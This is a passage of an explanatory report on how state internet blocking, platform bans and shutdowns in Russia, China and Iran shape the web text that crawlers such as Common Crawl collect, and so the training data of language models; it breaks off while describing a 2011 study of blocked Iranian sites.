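# How State Internet Blocking Changes the Text That Language Models Learn From, and the Values They Express

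## State internet blocking and how web text becomes training data

A large language model learns to write by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text. Developers call this text the pretraining corpus, and they take much of it from the public web. The web text available in a given language depends partly on governments, some of which block websites, ban social platforms, force the removal of pages or cut their country off from the global internet. Each of these measures can change what people write, and some also change what someone abroad can collect. A model trained on the resulting text may give different answers about politics, facts or values than it otherwise would. The evidence on whether this happens, and by how much, is much better for Chinese than for Russian or Persian.

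### Forms of state control

*Censorship Chokepoints* (Zhang and Sastry, 2025), a survey of censorship techniques, distinguishes hard chokepoints from soft ones. At a hard chokepoint, the censor acts openly and the information disappears permanently, as when a platform deletes a post or closes an activist's account. At a soft one, the censor slows a connection, manipulates search results or floods a topic with other material, but the original text stays online. A program that collects web pages for a training corpus can therefore still save that text, even if few people in the country manage to open it.

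Outward blocking stops people inside a country from reaching sites or platforms, usually foreign ones. Russia, for example, blocks the independent Russian news outlet Mediazona. The outlet's guide, *Russia’s internet censorship in 2026* (2026), describes the blocking of individual websites as the crude beginning of a system that now includes mass mobile internet shutdowns and traffic inspection. A law that took effect in 2019 made Russian internet providers install state equipment to inspect traffic. Before then, providers worked from a public blacklist. The equipment lets the regulator, Roskomnadzor, block a site without listing it, according to Human Rights Watch's *Disrupted, Throttled, and Blocked* (2025), which also cites a count of at least 418 news sites blocked since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

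China's Great Firewall works at the country's network borders. It can forge the reply when a browser looks up a site's address. It can also read the site's name in a request, even in most encrypted ones, and inject packets that break the connection. Hoang and Feamster (2024), in *Measuring the Great Firewall's Multi-layered Web Filtering Apparatus*, tested 1.02 billion domain names between February 2022 and September 2023. The filter for unencrypted traffic blocked about 943,000 registered domains, and the filter for encrypted traffic blocked about 55,000. Hoang and Feamster attribute the gap largely to the extra work needed to inspect encrypted requests.

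A platform ban is an outward block on a whole service. We name it separately because people write on platforms as well as read there. Telegram is the largest recent case. It had almost 96 million users in Russia in March 2026, and state agencies, opposition politicians and uncensored news outlets ran channels on it, as Kolomychenko (2026) explains in *Why Did Messaging App Telegram Fall From Grace in Russia?* The authorities slowed the app nationwide in February and gradually blocked it in April, following a ban on WhatsApp, according to RTÉ's *How Putin's regime is throttling the internet in Russia*.

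Some people get around such bans, but not everyone can. In October 2026 the Russian technology news site CNews (2026) reported in *Впервые с начала блокировок число российских пользователей WhatsApp рвануло вверх* that WhatsApp's audience on Android phones had begun to grow for the first time since the blocks, with Telegram not far behind. Human Rights Watch, however, cites estimates that about half of Russia's population does not know how to use a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through a server elsewhere. In Iran even a VPN may not be enough. Habibinia (2026) described Instagram and TikTok in *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks* as extremely difficult to reach through various VPN services.

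Content removal deletes the text itself, or the app or account that carries it. Human Rights Watch reports that Russian authorities press Apple, Google and Mozilla to take down independent media apps, podcasts and VPN software, and threaten fines and blocking if they refuse. In China, domestic platforms do much of the removal. Zhang and Sastry describe how the video-based social network YY checks chats against keyword lists and sends any flagged text to its server, along with the identities of the sender and receiver. People who know that a platform can identify them may decide not to write the message.

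In inbound geo-blocking, by contrast, a site inside the country refuses visitors whose IP address, the number that identifies a connection, places them abroad. Some Russian government websites open only from inside Russia, so a Russian who uses a VPN to read foreign news has to turn it off to reach those sites.

A shutdown cuts most or all of a country's connection to the global internet for a time. A shutdown in Iran that began in February 2026 lasted about 88 days, according to Vesteinsson (2026) in *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet*, the annual survey by the American organisation Freedom House. Russia's shutdowns have mostly affected mobile connections in particular places, including Moscow for 19 days in March 2026. Since September 2025, Russia has kept a register of services that providers should leave running during a shutdown, including state media, the social networks VK and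 Odnoklassniki, and the state-backed messenger Max. But during the shutdowns around Victory Day in May 2026, people reported that even listed sites would not open.

Democracies also block websites. In March 2022 the European Union banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik, and internet providers in its member states had to cut off access to them. Zhang and Sastry add Spain, where providers blocked sites connected with the 2017 Catalan independence referendum, and India, where providers have blocked several thousand websites under orders from courts and the central government. In Brazil a court order cut about 21 million users off from X.

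### From a web page to a model

Suppose that a journalist in exile publishes an article in Russian on a site that Russia has blocked. The article can reach a language model only if a crawler saves it. A crawler is a program that follows links across the web and stores the pages it is allowed and able to fetch. The best-known public collection of such pages comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit founded in 2007 that publishes a new crawl about once a month. Its August 2026 crawl contains 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*).

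A Mozilla Foundation study cited by Common Crawl found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of Common Crawl's data. More than 80% of the training tokens (words and word fragments) for OpenAI's GPT-3 came from this source. Large developers also run their own crawlers and seldom publish what they collect. Researchers studying a commercial model's training data therefore often examine Common Crawl instead, without knowing how closely the two match.

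The first step is discovery. Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, finds addresses through links on other pages and through sitemaps, which are lists of pages that site owners publish for crawlers. It does not take everything it finds. Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the dataset as a sample of the web, generally with a random subset of any one site. To set priorities, Common Crawl uses a measure called harmonic centrality. For a host x, one takes every other host y, counts the links on the shortest path from y to x, and adds up the inverses:

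H(x) = Σ 1 / d(y, x), summed over all hosts y other than x

If a thousand hosts link directly to the exiled journalist's site, they contribute 1,000 to its score. If the same hosts connect to it only through a chain of three links, they contribute about 333. A blocked outlet could therefore move down the crawler's list if sites in its home country stop linking to it, even if its pages stay the same. This follows from the formula, which doesn't measure how often it happens.

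Next, CCBot reads the site's robots.txt, a file in which the owner can tell crawlers to keep out, and requests the page only if the file allows it. CCBot identifies itself in each request and uses published IP addresses, so any site can easily refuse it. The August 2026 archive stores responses other than a successful page in separate files, so a researcher can distinguish pages that CCBot requested but did not get from pages it never requested, at least when the server responded.

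People disagree about what web crawlers may fetch. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* summarises an investigation by Alex Reisner in The Atlantic, which found millions of normally paywalled articles in Common Crawl's archive. Common Crawl replied that the investigation made several false and misleading claims.

After fetching a page, software discards its code and keeps the plain text. In the August crawl, the raw files take up 84.78 tebibytes in compressed form and the extracted text 5.84. Extraction loses speech in videos and words in images unless someone has also typed them onto the page. A classifier then labels the remaining text by language. These classifiers make mistakes on web text, so a Persian page may end up in another language's data or be left out entirely. In early 2026, Common Crawl and its partners released CommonLID,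 which tests classifiers on more than 350,000 lines in 109 languages, labelled by volunteers from the language communities.

Model developers and the groups that prepare corpora for them then filter the pages, typically with rules against very short, repetitive or spam-like text, and often with a program that scores how closely a page resembles writing they consider good. Google made its C4 corpus by applying such filters to one Common Crawl snapshot. A filter can have a political effect even if none of its criteria are political. For example, the consistent prose of a state news agency might pass more often than an argument on a forum. Developers also remove duplicate and near-duplicate documents (deduplication), so an article can have many more copies on the web than in the training data.

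Pretraining then adjusts the model's parameters to give a higher probability to the word that comes next in the corpus. Next, in post-training, developers teach the model to follow instructions, refuse some requests and express certain values. They can weaken a tendency the model learned from the corpus or add a new one. A chatbot's answer about the war in Ukraine, for example, is therefore not by itself evidence of what its corpus contained.

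### Why a firewall does not hide a page from a foreign crawler

A national firewall filters traffic between people in a country and servers outside it. When a crawler in the United States requests a page from a server in Germany, the traffic doesn't pass through Russian or Chinese equipment. An exiled journalist's article on that German server is therefore as easy to fetch after Russia or China blocks it as before. Blocking does not by itself keep a page out of a training corpus, so any effect on models has to come about in some other way.

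Some filtering also affects requests from abroad. The Great Firewall inspects traffic in both directions, which Hoang and Feamster used to measure it. Their machines outside China sent requests for domains towards machines inside, then watched for the packets that the firewall injects. A foreign crawler would set off the same filter if it requested a censored name from a server in China. Two large Chinese hosting companies, Aliyun and QCloud, also intercept unencrypted requests for domains that lack a government registration, wherever the visitor is.

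The crawler's location can also matter. A crawler on a network inside the European Union might be blocked by the ban on RT. Common Crawl's *Is one vantage point enough?* (2026) studied a related but harmless problem by testing the top million web hosts from five places on three continents to see which supported IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses. One place was enough to estimate the overall rate, but the results for 5,530 hosts showed that it was not enough for other purposes. Because the test concerned addressing rather than censorship, it cannot show how many hosts deliberately turn foreign visitors away.

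Most of what blocking does to a corpus therefore happens indirectly, through the decisions of authors, readers and site owners. An outlet that loses its readers at home may lose income and publish less. In spring 2026, people across Russia had serious difficulty opening most websites, including those of independent media, according to the International Press Institute's analysis *Russian independent media navigate Telegram throttling and mobile internet shutdowns*. Users who leave a banned platform for an approved one have reason to write more carefully there. Kolomychenko cites rights groups' finding that 15 percent of all criminal cases against anti-war Russians are linked to posts on VKontakte, the main Russian social network. Web crawlers cannot collect conversations that move into private chats on Max, whatever the participants think of the government.

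Blocking can also work against the censor. A ministry that blocks foreign visitors from its website keeps its own statements out of foreign archives. Supporters of a blocked outlet may copy its articles to new addresses, giving crawlers more chances to find them. It is not obvious in advance whether blocking helps or hurts the censor overall, and the answer could well differ between Russian, Persian and Chinese.

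Missing pages may matter little when many other sites carry the same facts. Common Crawl cites a 2025 conference paper which found that models lost almost no general knowledge when their developers left out sites that opt out of crawling through robots.txt. But a disputed arrest or a local protest may have only a handful of sources in a given language. Losing one outlet could then leave a data void, a topic on which little reliable text exists, and models would learn about it from whoever does write about it.

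### How to count the effects

A piece of bookkeeping helps to keep these effects apart. Sort the pages in a language by type of source, for instance state outlets and independent outlets. For each type, let W be the number of pages written, F the chance that a crawler fetches a page, and S the chance that a fetched page survives the filters, deduplication included. The share of type i in the finished corpus is then

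share of type i = (Wᵢ × Fᵢ × Sᵢ) / Σⱼ (Wⱼ × Fⱼ × Sⱼ)

where the sum runs over all types of source. If F and S are the fractions that actually got through each step, this is true by definition. Text that people never write lowers W. Text that exists but that no crawler collects lowers F. When state-approved writing fills the space, W rises for the state outlets.

In this example with invented numbers, state and independent outlets each write 100 pages. A crawler fetches 90% of the state pages and 60% of the independent ones, and the filters keep 80% of each. That leaves 100 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 state pages and 100 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 48 independent pages. State text makes up 60% of the resulting 120-page corpus, even though both groups wrote the same number of pages and the filters kept the same share of each.

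The ratio of state to independent pages here is 72 to 48, or 1.5. Any change in W, F or S multiplies that ratio. If the independent outlets lose their income and write only 50 pages, the ratio doubles to 3 and the state share rises to 75%. If instead the state outlets start to refuse foreign visitors, and the crawler gets 45% of their pages rather than 90%, the ratio halves to 0.75 and the state share falls to about 43%. If both things happen, the state share is 60% again, so someone who examined only the finished corpus would miss both changes.

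The share matters because of what pretraining rewards. Imagine a sentence about a disputed event that ends one way in state text and another way in independent text, and let s be the fraction of cases in the corpus with the state ending. If the model gives that ending a probability p, its average error in training is

−s log p − (1 − s) log(1 − p)

and this is smallest when p equals s. With 60% state text, a model that had nothing else to go on would give the state's version a probability of 60%.

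A real model's answers depend on more than the share of pages from each kind of source. If the wording of a question resembles one kind of source more than the other, the model can favour that source's version far more strongly than its overall share would suggest. The training data may also include English accounts of the same event. Page counts are only a rough measure of each source's influence, because models learn from tokens rather than pages and developers often give some sources extra weight. If state outlets publish long official documents and independent ones publish short posts, a corpus with 60% state pages could contain 80% state text.

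## What a crawler outside the country can reach

A crawler misses much of the web even when nobody tries to stop it. Paris, Paris and Baumann (2026), in *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage from Longitudinal Set Intersections*, put a figure on this for a crawl of German university websites. The crawl started from about 150 university domains, ran 15 times between December 2013 and December 2021, and stopped each time after roughly 100 million records. Nobody knew how many pages it could have reached in total, so they worked from the overlap between crawls. Suppose that each crawl takes a random fraction c of the available addresses, and that a fraction α of addresses survives from one year to the next. An address in one crawl then turns up in another crawl t years later with probability

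f(t) = c × αᵗ

On a logarithmic scale this is a straight line. Extending the line back to t = 0, before any page has had time to disappear, gives c. The results were c = 0.46 and α = 0.73, so each crawl caught a little under half of what it could have reached, and about 27% of addresses vanished every year. The 46% is rough because real crawlers don't pick pages at random. But if crawls normally miss more than half of the German university pages they could reach, a Russian or Persian page missing from an archive is weak evidence that anybody blocked it.

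Common Crawl's preference for well-linked hosts accounts for some of the gaps. For its April 2017 crawl, it added 390 million addresses that were at most two links from the home pages of the top 16 million hosts. According to a contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?*, the crawl also takes a percentage of the addresses in sitemaps, but only for domains that rank as important. A small Persian site with few inbound links can therefore be crawled very little even if its sitemap is complete. Rankings also change quickly. Common Crawl found that only 44% of the top 100,000 hosts in March 2026 were still in that group in July.

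Common Crawl acknowledges that its data has always been skewed towards English. Since October 2024 it has collected starting addresses in other languages, and Vaughan (2025), in *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers*, asked native speakers to check them. This can help the crawler find neglected sites, but not reach sites that refuse its requests.

### Chinese government sites seen from abroad

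The most thorough test of such refusals concerns China. For *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall*, Brussee (2026) tried to open all 13,508 sites in the official register of Chinese government websites from 14 places around the world, including Shanghai as a baseline. He ran the test in November 2025 through home internet connections, so that the requests would look like ordinary visits. He tried each site three times, each time from a different IP address and with a 15-second limit.

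From Shanghai, 91.3% of the sites opened, compared with 66.4% from Hong Kong and 64.9% from Taiwan. Fewer than half opened from the other locations tested, ranging from 49.7% in South Africa to 46.7% in the Netherlands. Sites failed to open for different reasons and at different stages of a request.

To reach a site, a crawler must first look up its IP address in the domain name system (DNS). An administrator can set up a site so that only DNS servers in China can get this address, which prevents a foreign crawler from finding the site. DNS lookups failed in 2.8% of requests. Brussee examined dozens of these failures by hand, and all were due to geo-blocking. Departments of the Tibetan government used this method most, and at least 41 prefecture-level cities used it on one or more sites.

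Most of the failures occurred at the next step, as the request travelled to the server. Between 38% and 40% of requests from outside mainland China timed out. Brussee traced one from the Netherlands to a provincial department in Shaanxi. It entered China quickly, moved between data centres in Huizhou, Beijing and Taiyuan, and got as far as Xi'an, but never reached the server.

Brussee thinks most of these time-outs are network faults. They cluster in places far from China's main internet gateways in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, and where they occur they tend to affect nearly every government site in the prefecture. A deliberate policy would more likely have started with politically contentious regions, yet Xinjiang and Tibet had few time-outs. He says politics could still be an indirect cause, because officials have no incentive to pay for good foreign connections. Inspection by the Great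 Firewall may also slow the traffic, though nobody has shown this.

Some requests fail at a content delivery network, a set of servers that deliver a site's pages from near the visitor. The sites of Shaoyang, a city in Hunan, sent foreign visitors to servers in France or the Netherlands, which returned an error. When Brussee directed his request to the network's Chinese servers instead, he got the same error, with a reference to what looked like a commercial firewall product. He estimates that under 1% of sites filter this way. This type of filtering is the hardest to recognise because the error looks like an ordinary malfunction.

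Finally, the server can receive the request, check the IP address and refuse. Between 5.5% and 7% of sites did this, usually with the standard code 403, "Forbidden". The government of Anhui, a province of more than 60 million people, has consistently refused foreign addresses since October 2022, and the Supreme People's Court has done so on its Chinese-language site since September 2023. One local site in Zhejiang showed foreign visitors a message that it had blocked their address because of a suspected attack, even if that address had never contacted the site before.

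For the United States, DNS and server refusals total 1,125 sites, or 8.3% of the sites. Some of the sites that timed out would presumably also have refused the request if it had reached them. Including these, Brussee estimates a total of up to 1,420 sites, or 10.5%. The often-quoted "about 10%" is therefore partly an extrapolation.

A real crawler might reach fewer sites than his home connections did. When Common Crawl tested a million hosts, the main site of the US telecoms regulator refused every request from all five of Common Crawl's machines. Common Crawl considers this consistent with a blanket refusal of data-centre addresses. If Chinese sites do the same, crawlers lose more pages than human readers abroad do. But a crawler can wait longer than 15 seconds and try again next month, which would let it reach some of the sites that timed out.

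### Why officials turn foreign visitors away

Brussee found no public Chinese law or policy document that mentions geo-blocking. He attributes the practice to how Beijing supervises local officials. Since 2019 the central government has inspected government websites every year, and the results affect officials' careers. A site fails automatically if it leaks state secrets, if its management causes "serious negative opinion", or if it loads slowly. Inspectors don't have to test loading speed from abroad, so an official can remove a possible source of trouble by blocking foreign visitors without hurting the site's evaluation.

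Chinese officials fear, in part, that foreigners will combine many harmless documents into something revealing. In 2018 an article on the website of China's state secrets administration warned that big data blurs the line between confidential and other information, and mentioned the investigative group Bellingcat. In 2022 the State Council, China's cabinet, told officials to prevent secrets from leaking when published data is combined. That same year the UN human rights office drew extensively on Chinese government websites for its report on possible crimes against humanity in Xinjiang. Authorities later removed several of the sources, then put them back without the sensitive passages.

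Brussee calls this evidence circumstantial. The timing fits, since Anhui began consistent blocking a few months after the State Council's document. But Anhui could also have blocked foreigners to protect against attacks that flood a server with traffic. Slightly under half of such attacks on China came from abroad in 2019. The two motives are hard to separate because Chinese officials count both as cybersecurity.

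Blocking is uneven, which makes a single national order unlikely. Anhui and Henan block on a large scale, but most provinces do not. Jiangxi blocked all its provincial-level sites in early 2025 and later reversed this, though five of its cities kept blocking. The national legislature had a block in place for three days in May 2024. About a third of the sites that block the rest of the world are still open to visitors from Hong Kong and Taiwan.

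These refusals and time-outs lower F, the chance that a crawler fetches a page, only for state sources, so they work against a pro-state tilt. The effect on political slant could still be small. The register that Brussee used lists government bodies, so his test did not cover party newspapers and news agencies, which have good reason to want foreign readers. When a crawler can't reach a county government's website, the missing text may be mostly notices, regulations and local figures that no newspaper reprints. The Xinjiang report shows that critics can use this material too, so a corpus without it lacks some of the evidence for criticism of the government as well as some government text.

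### Registration walls and crawler bans

A site can also let anyone open its front page but limit the contents to registered users. In 2022 and 2023, foreigners lost access to several large Chinese databases: the academic collection CNKI, the company register Qichacha and the financial data service Wind. China's internet regulator cited a cybersecurity review for CNKI. Aiqicha, another company database, states on its site that "relevant laws and regulations" temporarily prevent it from allowing access from outside mainland China.

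Brussee does not count these cases as geo-blocking, although Aiqicha's notice refers to the visitor's region. Such sites usually restrict foreign access by cancelling licences and requiring real-name registration with a Chinese phone number linked to an identity card. Government sites can't easily do the same, because they have to serve citizens who have no phone number or little skill with computers, so their main remaining tool is blocking by IP address.

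A web crawler does not open accounts, so when a site requires one, it saves only the login page. The text lost this way has no obvious political slant. CNKI holds academic work, and a crawler without a licence probably got few complete articles from it even before 2022. Losing such text may affect the accuracy of a model's answers about Chinese companies or Chinese medicine more than the views it expresses about the Communist Party.

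Site owners can also admit people and refuse crawlers, either by a rule in robots.txt or by rejecting the requests. The Russian state has encouraged this. According to TASS's *Russian Internet regulator uncovers AI bot gathering web data* (2023), on 13 December 2023 a monitoring centre under the regulator Roskomnadzor notified hosting companies that it had detected GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for gathering training data. The centre told them to assess the risk to personal data and other sensitive information, and to apply rules blocking the bot's requests if they found a risk.

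The measure left the decision to hosting companies and named only one crawler, OpenAI's GPTBot. A host that blocked GPTBot could still admit Common Crawl's CCBot, and OpenAI could then get the same page from Common Crawl's archive. Blocking GPTBot alone therefore would not reliably keep a page out of foreign training data.

The web-scraping company Zyte found a rule against GPTBot in the robots.txt files of 11.2% of the Russian sites it examined, the highest rate for any single crawler in its *State of Web Access 2026* (2026). This doesn't establish that Roskomnadzor's notice led sites to exclude GPTBot, because there is no comparable figure from before the notice and publishers in many countries exclude AI crawlers for commercial reasons. Russian sites also use active anti-bot software less often than sites worldwide (17.2% against 20.2%), which doesn't suggest a general campaign against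 crawlers.

More recent Russian measures concern the whole network. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Directive Expands Internet Control* discusses a vaguely worded directive that parts of the Russian press took as preparation for cutting the country off from the global internet. Such a cut would stop every foreign crawler. Members of parliament denied that this was the plan, and one of them, Sergei Boyarskii, said, "We are not going on the path of China."

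Russian government sites began geo-blocking foreign visitors in 2022, when they came under heavy attack from abroad after the invasion of Ukraine. If such blocking had spread widely across the Russian web, the .ru domain's share of foreign archives should have fallen. That share did not collapse in Common Crawl, where .ru addresses made up 4.79% of pages in 2021, 4.14% in 2022 and 4.56% in the first crawls of 2026 (Common Crawl, 2026). But almost all government sites could have disappeared from the archive without visibly changing these figures, because it covers more than a million .ru hosts.

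### Iran in 2026

Iran went offline twice between January and May 2026 and was connected for most of February, which is about as close to an experiment as the subject offers. According to the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, the first shutdown began on 8 January. Apart from brief returns around 21 and 25 January, traffic stayed near zero until it began to recover properly on the 27th. On 28 February, as the United States and Israel attacked Iran, traffic fell to well under 1% of its earlier level. It picked up again on 26 May, but reached only 40% of the year's maximum that day, and 91.6% of web requests came from Tehran.

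The way the authorities did this affects what a crawler can reach. Iran left most of its addresses in the routing tables that direct traffic around the world. Only those under the newer IPv6 system disappeared, and they had not returned by late May. Cloudflare concludes that Iran filtered connections or admitted only approved ones. A foreign crawler could therefore have a route to an Iranian server but get no response. It is unclear how often this happened, because Cloudflare measured traffic coming out of Iran, not whether servers there answered requests from abroad.

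Iran's own network kept running throughout the shutdown. ASL19's *The Myth of 'Domestic Internet' in Iran* (2026) describes the National Information Network, a state-controlled system on which banking and other domestic services continue during a shutdown. The government makes busy domestic services move their data onto it, so many of the sites Iranians read most are on a network the state can cut off from the rest of the internet. A crawler outside Iran can still reach a Persian site hosted in Germany, but the site's editors in Tehran may be unable to update it.

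Approved users kept their foreign connections, which a government spokesperson confirmed went to "those who can better deliver the message". ASL19 reports that during the January shutdown, even the country's largest official media outlets lost their connection, and most of the news networks still active on Telegram had links to the Revolutionary Guards.

The survey company W3Techs estimates each month what share of websites uses a given language. Its *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) gives the following figures for Persian, shown here alongside the state of Iran's internet connection.

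| Date in 2026 | Persian share of websites | Iran's connection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 1.1% | Open |
| 1 February | 0.9% | Recovering for five days |
| 1 March | 0.9% | Second day of the new shutdown |
| 1 April | 0.9% | Shut down |
| 1 May | 0.8% | Shut down |
| 1 June | 0.7% | Partly restored for six days |
| 1 July | 0.8% | After the partial restoration |
| 1 August | 0.9% | After the partial restoration |

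The share had been 1.1% every month since August 2025. No other share in the table fell and recovered by as much over the same period, so the shutdowns were very probably part of the cause.

The published figures are rounded, so they give only a range for each change. A published 1.1% could be anything from 1.05% to 1.15%, and 0.7% could be anything from 0.65% to 0.75%. Persian therefore lost between 0.3 and 0.5 percentage points from January to June, or 29% to 43% of its January share. By August it had recovered between 0.1 and 0.3 points.

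The timing also fits poorly with the idea that Iranian sites simply dropped out of the survey whenever the country went offline. In that case, the share should have risen during February and fallen again during March, but it did neither. A survey that rechecks each site only occasionally would smooth out such movements, and some sites may have closed permanently in January. Slow drift is another possibility, since the shares of other languages changed by similar amounts. Indonesian rose from 0.9% to 1.2% between January and mid-August, and Chinese rose from 1.1% to 1.3% between February and April.

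Persian's share of websites began a much larger fall in 2022, from 3.5% that January to 1.1% in January 2026, according to W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026). The repression that followed the protests of autumn 2022 is a doubtful explanation, because the shares of other languages also changed sharply. Over the same four years German rose from 2.0% to 5.9% and Portuguese from 0.7% to 4.1%. German had stood at 5.6% in 2018, and it is implausible that most German websites disappeared and then came back, so W3Techs must have changed which sites it counts, or how. Turkish and Vietnamese also peaked in 2022 and then declined steeply. Persian fell by 69%, Turkish by 59% and Vietnamese by 47%. Some of the extra Persian loss may be real, but these figures can't show how much.

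Common Crawl's archive would allow a better test, since it records individual pages and its crawl dates line up well with the shutdowns. The February crawl ran from the 6th to the 19th, between the two shutdowns, and collected 2.1 billion pages from 45.5 million hosts (Common Crawl, 2026). The March crawl ran from the 5th to the 17th, in the middle of the second shutdown, and collected 1.97 billion pages from 44 million hosts (Common Crawl, 2026). The June crawl ran from the 2nd to the 18th, just after the partial restoration, and collected 2.10 billion pages from 40.8 million hosts (Foppiano, Paris and Çelikkanat, *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026).

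These totals do not separate out Iran because Common Crawl's yearly statistics list only the sixteen most common top-level domains, and .ir is not among them. As a baseline, Common Crawl (2025) counted 10.3 million pages under .ir, or 0.38% of URLs, from about 104,000 hosts in March 2025, ten months before the first shutdown. Anyone can produce the missing numbers for April 2026, in the middle of the shutdown, by querying that month's index of 2.19 billion pages through Hugging Face (2026), a platform for sharing models and data. Each entry records the page's language, its top-level domain and the outcome of the request.

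The number of hosts in the whole archive fell by about 10% between February and June, so a 10% fall in Iranian hosts over the same period would not be unusual. Monthly totals also vary with the supply of starting addresses, the rules for revisiting pages and technical problems (Common Crawl, 2025). CCBot returns less and less often to pages that seldom change, and a page missing from one month's crawl may still be in the collection from an earlier one. Common Crawl (2026) therefore considers a single month a poor measure of how much of a site it holds.

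Crawling errors can change a country's share of the crawl more than any of these effects. The .uk domain fell from 2.38% of Common Crawl's pages in 2021 to 0.77% in 2023, then recovered to 2.09% in 2024. Brazil's and Australia's domains dipped in the same way. An error in Common Crawl's exclusion list probably caused these dips. From September 2022 to October 2023, it kept a number of two-level country domains (the same type as .co.uk) out of the crawl. The British dip was proportionally larger than the Persian one of 2026, so someone who saw only the figures could have wrongly concluded that Britain had blocked access from abroad.

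### How much of the web is Chinese?

Published estimates of the share of the web that is in Chinese differ by a factor of about fifteen. W3Techs gives 1.3% of websites for August 2026. *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026), from OBDILCI, a research group that tracks languages online, gives 19.04% of web pages, slightly below English at 20.08%.

One reason is the choice of sites. OBDILCI also gives the Chinese share for the million most visited sites alone, and it is only 2.77%. OBDILCI points out that the list of those sites comes from ranking services with a strong bias towards European languages. A website can have hundreds of millions of Chinese readers and still rank low if the service measures little of the traffic in China.

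Chinese's measured share of the web also depends on whether sites or pages are counted. If nine English sites have 10 pages each and one Chinese site has 21, Chinese has 10% of the sites but 19% of the pages. Chinese writing is concentrated on a few very large platforms, and a count of sites gives each of them the same weight as a dentist's website. Sites in several languages complicate the count further. OBDILCI counts every language version, and finds an average of three per site among the million most visited.

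Foreign surveys may also miss Chinese sites that time out or refuse their connections. This can't be the main explanation, though, because the two sources disagree even more over Hindi, whose websites China's blocking doesn't affect. OBDILCI puts Hindi at 3.77% of pages, while W3Techs puts it below 0.1% of sites. They nearly agree on Russian and Persian. OBDILCI's figures are 3.75% and 0.86% of pages, and W3Techs' were 3.7% and 1.1% of sites in January 2026. The sources probably diverge most on the languages of China and India because they differ in how they treat countries with many internet users and few sites in the international rankings. Part of OBDILCI's data is also estimated rather than measured, so its 19% is no more reliable than the low figures.

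Whether Persian appears over- or under-represented among popular sites depends on the source. W3Techs (2025) found Persian on 1.8% of the top million sites in December 2025 and on 3.2% of the top thousand. OBDILCI puts it at 0.28% of pages among the million most visited sites. The two sources use different rankings and different units.

The amount of Chinese text a model developer gets from Common Crawl is much closer to the low estimates. In the March 2025 crawl, China's .cn domain accounted for 1.03% of addresses, a figure that leaves out the many Chinese sites that use .com and similar domains. The .cn domain accounted for 2.14% of hosts, about twice its share of addresses, because the crawler took few pages from each host. It took an average of about 28, compared with 96 for .ru, 99 for .ir and 91 for Taiwan's .tw.

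If a few giant platforms held most Chinese text and the crawler could read them freely, .cn would probably have a larger share of pages than of hosts, rather than a smaller one. Slow connections, refusals and login walls could all keep the crawler from going deeper into sites. But .cn may also contain unusually many nearly empty sites. The domains .xyz and .top, which belong to no country, have similar averages of 28 and 24 pages per host. Stored error responses could help distinguish refusals from empty sites, but they would not show time-outs, the most common failure in Brussee's test.

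## How bans change what people write: platforms and encyclopedias

After a ban, some authors write less, which lowers the number of pages written (W), and others move to private chats, which lowers the chance that a crawler fetches their text (F). Self-censorship is harder to count. If a blogger replaces a post about an arrested neighbour with one about gardening, the number of pages stays the same, so the change can only be found by reading them.

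### Chinese Wikipedia after the 2005 block

The most precise measurement of lost writing comes from Chinese Wikipedia, which mainland China blocked on 19 October 2005. Volunteers in Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and elsewhere could still edit it, but they cut their contributions by 42.8% on average, according to Zhang and Zhu (2011), in *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute*.

Economic theory had mostly predicted the opposite. An encyclopedia is free to everyone, so each volunteer is tempted to leave the work to others, and that temptation should weaken when many of the others disappear. Zhang and Zhu (2007), in *Group Size and Incentive to Contribute*, an earlier version of the article, explained the fall by adding a social motive to the usual model. A volunteer who is just undecided about contributing satisfies

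g + U′(nk) + V(n, k) = c

Here c is the cost of contributing and g is the pleasure of giving. The group has n members, of whom a fraction k contribute. U′ is what the volunteer gains from a slightly better encyclopedia, and it shrinks as the number of contributors, nk, grows. V is the social reward, which grows with the size of the group. A block reduces n, which raises U′ but lowers V. The model alone doesn't determine which change is larger.

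Wikipedia stores every edit, so Zhang and Zhu could count the characters each registered contributor added and deleted each week. Wikipedia does not publish where contributors live, so they treated people as unaffected by the block if they had joined before it began and edited at least once between 1 November 2005 and 10 October 2006, while it was in force. Of the 6,042 contributors who had joined before the block, 1,377 met this test. They compared these contributors' output before 19 October with their output after 31 October, allowing for how long each person had been a member.

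In the 2007 version, the logarithm of a person's weekly total fell by 0.543 after the block, a drop of about 42% (e^−0.543 is about 0.58). The percentage is approximate, partly because Zhang and Zhu added 1 to every total before taking logarithms, since some people wrote nothing in some weeks.

To test the social explanation, the researchers looked at the pages where contributors introduce themselves and talk to one another. People who had written more on these pages before the block reduced their contributions more after it. The estimates imply that contributions fell by only about 23% for someone who had written nothing there.

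Zhang and Zhu also checked other possible causes of the fall in contributions. Contributions did not fall in the same weeks of 2003 or 2004, which makes a seasonal effect unlikely. The fall was about as large after they excluded 2,500 categories of contentious articles, which suggests that it did not happen because there were fewer political quarrels without mainland editors. It was also about as large among people who had typed at least one traditional Chinese character and so probably lived outside the mainland. The block therefore reduced contributions to Chinese Wikipedia on ordinary subjects as well as on politics.

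The 2007 data contain 10,657 weekly observations, or about eight per person, so the estimate describes only the first weeks after the block. The sample leaves out anyone who quit at once and never returned, so the true loss is probably larger than the estimate. But the number of new contributors dropped at first and then grew faster than before, most likely because the block brought Wikipedia publicity. The total amount of new text could therefore have recovered even if existing volunteers remained less active.

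### Blocked Iranian sites that kept publishing

Some authors keep writing after their sites are blocked. In *National Web Studies*, Rogers, Weltevrede and colleagues (2012) studied the Iranian web as it stood in July 2011, two years after the protests over the 2009 presidential election. They collected more than 10,000 hosts from services that list or rank websites for Iranian or Persian-speaking readers, then requested each site from the Netherlands and through 12 proxy servers in Iran. They treated a site as probably blocked if it opened in the Netherlands but came back as "Forbidden" in Iran.

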